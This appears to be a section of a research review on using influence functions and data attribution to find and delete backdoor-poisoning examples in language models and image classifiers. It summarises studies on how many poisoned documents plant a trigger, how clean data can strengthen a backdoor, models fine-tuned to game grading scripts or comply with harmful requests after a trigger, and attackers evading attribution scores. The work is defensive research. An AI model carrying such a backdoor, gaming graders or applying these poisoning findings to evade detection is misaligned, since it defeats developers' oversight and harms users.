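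False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries the trigger and the detector flags 4% of clean inputs. For every triggered input, the detector would flag about 400 clean ones, and tracing those would lead to ordinary training data. Grouping the flagged inputs may help. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that, in a model with two backdoors, the inputs that triggered each one formed a separate cluster. A developer could then combine the influence scores across a cluster, as in the Δ-Influence tests.

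No published work appears to have tested flagging inputs with posterior covariance, followed by attribution and retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd come closest, using gradient similarity for both flagging and attribution. They measure each training example's influence on each test input by summing the cosine similarities between their gradients over several checkpoints. An attacker who can add only a few poisoned examples needs each one to have a strong effect, so the method flags test inputs that have an unusual number of highly influential training examples. It requires the training data but no trusted set. It identified the attacked inputs almost perfectly for a speech backdoor, an image backdoor and a text-poisoning attack.

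The second step is to delete the most influential examples, retrain, and repeat until the model's answer to the attacked input changes. This guarantees success on that input, so other triggered inputs are a better test. On the speech backdoor, tracing a single input removed 98.4% of the poisons and 0.07% of the clean data, and the attack success rate over all triggered inputs fell from 100% to 4.7%. On the image backdoor, the success rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

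But Hammoudeh and Lowd started these deletion runs from randomly chosen inputs that they knew to be under attack, not from inputs that their detector had flagged. They tested detection and deletion separately, so the results don't show what a false alarm would do. They also warn that their detector may miss attacks that make up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because the poisons then no longer stand out. Poisons make up 10% of the science data used by Zhe Li and colleagues.

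## Groups of examples, data mixtures and training randomness

Scores that estimate the effect of removing a single example can also miss poisoned examples when there are many of them. If 500 examples teach the same backdoor, deleting any one of them barely changes the model's behaviour, so even a method that predicted the effect of each deletion perfectly would score all 500 near zero.

### How many poisons have to go

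In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

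Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate.

Deleting poisons and retraining amounts to training with fewer poisons, so the result depends on how many remain. Cutting the number to 100 would be enough to prevent the gibberish backdoor. That takes a recall of 60% if the attacker planted 250 poisons, 80% for 500 and 98% for 5,000. The threshold will differ for other behaviours. For the science backdoor of Zhe Li and colleagues, about 126 remaining poisons were too few to install the backdoor and about 390 were enough.

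A developer who can't find that many could keep training the model on clean data. Souly and colleagues tried this on a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor slowly weakened, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

### Adding up the scores in a group

The usual way to score a group is to add up its members' influences. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that these sums correlated well with the actual effects across many kinds of groups and several real datasets, even when the sums had large errors. It also shows theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general. A developer could use such sums to choose which data source to investigate first, but not to predict whether deleting it will end the behaviour.

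*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) helps explain the correlation. It shows that, averaged over random training sets, the effect of deleting a group equals the sum of its members' influences plus a residual. For 500 redundant poisoned examples, nearly all of the effect would be in the residual.

Including higher-order terms as a remedy has had mixed results in neural networks. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a second-order estimate of how the parameters shift, which helped in linear models. In deep networks, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

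Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first-order shift and expand the behaviour measure instead:

$$B(\hat\theta_{-S})-B(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\nabla B^\top\delta_S+\tfrac12\,\delta_S^\top H_B\,\delta_S,\qquad \delta_S=H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i .$$

$H_B$ is again the matrix of second derivatives of $B$. Expanding the last term gives one product for every pair of examples in the group. If $B$ is a loss that curves upwards, two examples that push the parameters in the same direction have a positive product, so deleting both raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

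Heo and colleagues tested this on groups of similar examples, which are the hardest case for summed influence scores. They used six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, and retrained from scratch without each group. The rank correlation between summed scores and actual effects ranged from strong on handwritten digits to near zero on the harder combinations. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. Also adding Basu, You and Feizi's term either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

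The improvement is large, but the formula still uses a first-order estimate of how far the parameters move, which is the main source of error for a redundant backdoor. In the nine-poison model, deleting all nine poisons would raise the loss on the wrong answer by 0.495, but the corrected estimate is 0.013. The correction is zero if $B$ is linear in the parameters, as a logit is in a linear model. The tests measured average loss on held-out data and included no poisons.

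The pairwise term was also useful for choosing training data. From about 270,000 instruction-following examples, Heo and colleagues chose 13,534 for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. The average score was 57.3 when they chose the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.0 when they chose at random, and 66.9 when they chose greedily with the pairwise term. The greedy method did better because it penalizes candidates that resemble examples already chosen.

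This has the same drawback as information gain for deleting a backdoor. The formula avoids that drawback when it is used to choose deletions that raise the loss on the bad answer, because selecting a poisoned example then raises the scores of its copies. Heo and colleagues did not test that use.

A developer who already has candidate groups, such as all images in one style, can use further training instead of the formula. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, briefly trains the existing model further to estimate the effect of leaving out a group. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch for each group.

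### When no single image matters

Redundancy also occurs without an attacker. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026), of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, studied it in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They examined a generated image's counterfactual radius, which is the most it could have changed if any one training image, person or artist had been missing from the training data.

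Retraining for every missing image would take far too long, so the researchers built models from which they could remove data directly. Each model averages the outputs of several networks, and each training image is used to train a different combination of them. If the images are grouped by artist, four networks provide six different pairs, enough for six artists. To remove the artist whose work trained networks 1 and 2, the program averages only networks 3 and 4. Every other artist's work trained at least one of the remaining networks. Twenty networks would provide enough combinations for 184,756 images.

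Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these models on between 256 and 162,770 images. The average counterfactual radius shrank as the number of training images grew. Leaving a person or an artist out of the training data also had less effect when the dataset was larger. In one example, the training image closest to a generated landscape was an eighteenth-century view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work from the 50,000 training images left the generated landscape almost unchanged.

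Dai and Gifford split sets of handwritten digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time. The effect shrank as the dataset grew, even though each group was always the same share of the data, so a missing image's smaller share of a large dataset does not fully explain why it matters less. They also trained 1,280 ordinary diffusion models, each missing one image, and found the same decline between datasets of 256 and 1,024 images. The decline is therefore not an artefact of averaging networks, at least at that small scale.

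In most cases the change was small but not zero. In a test with black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical no matter which training image was left out. Dai and Gifford also looked at only one image, person or artist at a time, and they stress that their results don't rule out attribution to larger subsets.

Dai and Gifford suspect that large datasets repeat the same features many times, so removing duplicates might make attribution easier. For poisoned data, it may therefore help to group near-copies and score each group as a unit. But a model can still learn a behaviour after every direct example is removed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training set. Their models still learned the pattern because related constructions remained.

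### Clean data that switches a backdoor on

When poisoned examples are redundant, each one matters less because the others can have the same effect. Clarke and colleagues use the term "homeopathic learning" for cases where poison that does little by itself creates a backdoor once clean data is added. In one such case, lists of numbers taught a model to answer Michael in German.

In a case closer to a real safety problem, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on small tasks in which the assistant games the grading criterion. Each task had a system prompt that gave the model only one goal, to pass the grading script. Researchers use such inoculation prompts so that a model links the cheating to the instruction and behaves well when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt.

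After training on poisoned examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, up from 4.3% before training. With 20% poisoned and 80% clean examples, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. The two inoculation-prompt rates after training are averages of each run's highest rate, so they may overstate the rate at the end of training.

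Every training set in this experiment had 970 examples, so the mixture contained only about 194 poisoned ones. Replacing the other 776 poisoned examples with clean ones more than doubled the misalignment. The approach that worked best for Rosser and colleagues was also to replace poisoned documents with clean ones, but this can make a conditional behaviour stronger if some poisoned documents remain.

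The clean data had the most effect when it resembled the poison. The rate was 9.7% with general instructions in place of the matched tasks, and 6.0% with maths word problems, which was no higher than with poison alone.

Clarke and colleagues found a similar result in an image classifier. They put a white patch in the bottom-right corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The trained network classified 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with this patch as 7, although no training image of those digits had the patch. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the share rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the rise.

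### The regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression. It treats the trait in a response as the sum of one contribution from the task, $b_{\text{task}}$, and one from the trigger, $b_{\text{trig}}$. Each of the $n_p$ poisoned examples contains both the task and the trigger and shows the trait at strength 1. Each of the $n_c$ clean examples contains only the task and shows no trait. Ignoring noise, training minimises

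$$n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2 .$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ are penalties that keep the model close to the original. The number $q$ measures how well the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same tasks.

The poisoned examples constrain only the sum of the two contributions, so the penalties decide how the trait is split between them. The task is a much larger feature of the input than a name, which means that a smaller change to the weights can attach the trait to it. The penalty $a$ is therefore much smaller than $c$, and with poison alone nearly all of the trait goes to the task. It then has no effect in ordinary conversation, where that task does not occur. Clean examples add to the penalty on the task and so push the trait onto the trigger. The solution is

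$$b_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)} .$$

With the paper's illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the trigger's share of the trait rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples.

When clean data is plentiful, the last term in the denominator becomes negligible and the result depends only on the number of poisons. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that what matters is the number of poisons rather than their share of the data. Their attacks probably never lacked contrast, because pretraining data always contains plenty of ordinary text without the trigger.

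Measurements of activations in the German-answering models also support the explanation. After training on poison alone, the activations had moved slightly in the direction associated with German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. After training on the mixture, they had moved about six times as far in that direction when the prompt mentioned Michael, and hardly at all when it mentioned other names.

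Another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data, although the regression predicts that poisoned examples alone should never work. The regression also leaves out the optimiser, but the German backdoor did not form in Gemma when Clarke and colleagues used plain SGD instead of AdamW.

### What score should the clean examples get?

The regression can also show what removal scores the clean examples would get. The next table uses the same constants, with 5,000 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones. The first-order estimate adds up the effects of slightly lowering each example's weight.

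| Examples deleted | Actual change in the trigger's share | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All poisoned examples | −0.760 | −0.173 |
| Half of the poisoned examples | −0.141 | −0.087 |
| All clean examples | −0.729 | −0.009 |
| Half of the clean examples | −0.009 | −0.004 |

Deleting either all the poisoned examples or all the clean ones removes nearly all of the backdoor. But a single poisoned example scores about 400 times as high as a single clean one, so an influence ranking would put the poisons first and barely show that the clean data matters. The ranking is useful to a developer who only wants to find the poisons, but it would mislead one who wants to know why the backdoor formed.

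A Shapley value gives a more balanced answer by averaging a group's effect over every order in which the groups could be added to the training set. Here the poisoned group gets 0.396 and the clean group 0.364, because neither has much effect without the other. Computing these values for real models takes many training runs, so it is practical only for a few groups.

Even if the two groups contribute almost equally to the backdoor, the developer should treat them differently. Deleting the poisons leaves useful data that doesn't teach the trait, whereas deleting the clean data leaves 5,000 poisons that would create the backdoor again once someone added similar clean data. The developer therefore needs information that no removal score provides, such as which source wrote the examples.

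For the same reason, testing a suspicious dataset by itself can miss what it will do in a mixture. As a precaution, developers can test it together with clean examples of the same tasks. They can also remove features that mark where each example came from. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the training examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%. In practice, developers would have to remove the right feature without knowing what the trigger was.

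### Models that have not finished training

Basu, Pope and Feizi argued in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of removing even one training example and retraining. The accuracy of these predictions seemed to depend heavily on the network's width and depth, the penalty on large weights, the method of inverting the curvature matrix and the choice of test example.

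Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions mostly give accurate estimates, but of something other than the effect of retraining. They split the disagreement with retraining into five parts. The first three arise because retraining starts from random weights while an influence function describes a change to the trained model, because damping keeps that change small, and because training has usually stopped before reaching a minimum. The other two are errors from using a linear approximation and from inverting the curvature matrix inexactly. In every network they tried, these two errors contributed much less than the other three parts.

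Stopping early matters because further training changes the model whether or not an example is present. Suppose more training would lower the loss on a query from 2.00 to 1.50, or to 1.51 if a certain example were left out. Comparing the model trained further without the example to the original gives a change of −0.49, which combines −0.50 from the extra training and +0.01 from leaving out the example.

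To isolate that effect, Bae and colleagues replace the training labels with the model's current predictions. The current parameters are then optimal by construction, and any movement comes from the change in one example's weight. For example $j$, the new parameters minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_i D\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\hat\theta)\big)-\varepsilon\,\ell_j(\theta)+\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

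where $N$ is the number of training examples, $D$ measures how far the outputs have moved, $\delta$ is the damping, and $\varepsilon=1/N$ corresponds to deletion. This is the proximal Bregman response function that Grosse and colleagues later used to check their estimates for language models.

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples of handwritten digits, one at a time, and compared influence estimates with all three kinds of result. The table gives the rank correlations.

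| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Further training from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

A correlation of up to about 0.45 could easily arise by chance with only 20 deletions, so the first column gives no evidence that influence functions predict retraining. Random variation between runs may partly explain this lack of evidence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later found that predictions which look useless for individual runs can match the average over many seeds.

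The reply is less reassuring for a developer who wants to delete hundreds of examples. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data, the linear approximation became much less accurate, and the results of retraining from random weights differed more from the results of continuing from the trained model.

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) shows that influence functions predict how fine-tuning with a slightly changed loss affects a model, but only for a limited time before their accuracy fades. A developer can therefore use influence functions to shortlist examples, but has to do a full training run without those examples to find out the effect of removing them.

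### Different runs, different examples

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat the trained model as a draw from a posterior, which makes every attribution score a random variable. They found that noise from the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches often hides the influence of a single example. They recommend trusting attribution scores only for the rare pairs of training and test examples whose influence stands out from the noise.

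The effect of deleting a single example can be hard to confirm because training is random. Suppose deleting one example changes the behaviour measure by 0.01 on average, and the random seed makes the measure vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would take about 800 training runs with the example and 800 without it to make the effect twice its standard error. If deleting a whole group changes the measure by 1, one run with the group and one without would be enough. Scoring groups can therefore help with noise as well as redundancy.

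In some data, the examples that matter also change from run to run. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on lists of uniformly random numbers. No teacher model had written them, so they contained no hidden trait. For each number, Long and Paulo estimated whether training on it would push the model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite. They then trained the original model again on the same lists, leaving some numbers out of the loss.

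The original model named the elephant about 17% of the time. When Long and Paulo left out the 27% of numbers scored as lowering this rate the most, it rose to 80%, averaged over five seeds. When they left out the 27% scored as raising it the most, the rate fell to about zero. Leaving out a random 27% had little effect, so the scores identified numbers that changed the behaviour.

Yet the numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same training recipe. When Long and Paulo used scores from a model already trained on the lists, the elephant rate rose to between 50% and 83%, depending on how many numbers they left out. When they used scores from the original model, it rose only to between 25% and 28%. They describe the work as preliminary and don't know why it happens.

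Rankings of bad advice were much more stable between seeds of the same model than rankings of random numbers. Bad advice has a meaning that every run can learn, while random numbers may affect a model only through accidental details of its weights. A developer can check whether rankings are stable by scoring the data with two or three seeds. Averaging the rankings should reduce the remaining noise if they agree, but if they differ, no single list of examples will be right for every future run.

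Methods that follow a model through training, such as MAGIC and SOURCE, don't assume that training has reached a minimum, so they can handle early stopping. Sindlinger and colleagues note that these methods could match the effect of deleting an example more closely, but left them out of their tests because they don't scale well to many queries. MAGIC was among the best methods on Rosser and colleagues' data. But a score computed by following one run may depend on that run's seed and data order, so it may not hold for the next run.

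Retraining without the flagged examples directly tests whether deleting them removes the behaviour, whichever method flagged them. One run is not enough, because deleting only some of the poisons from the science data removed the backdoor in some runs but not in others. The developer should repeat the test with several seeds and compare it with random deletions of the same size. Attackers may also design their data to evade a known score. The list of flagged examples could then look convincing, but the retrained model would still respond to the trigger.
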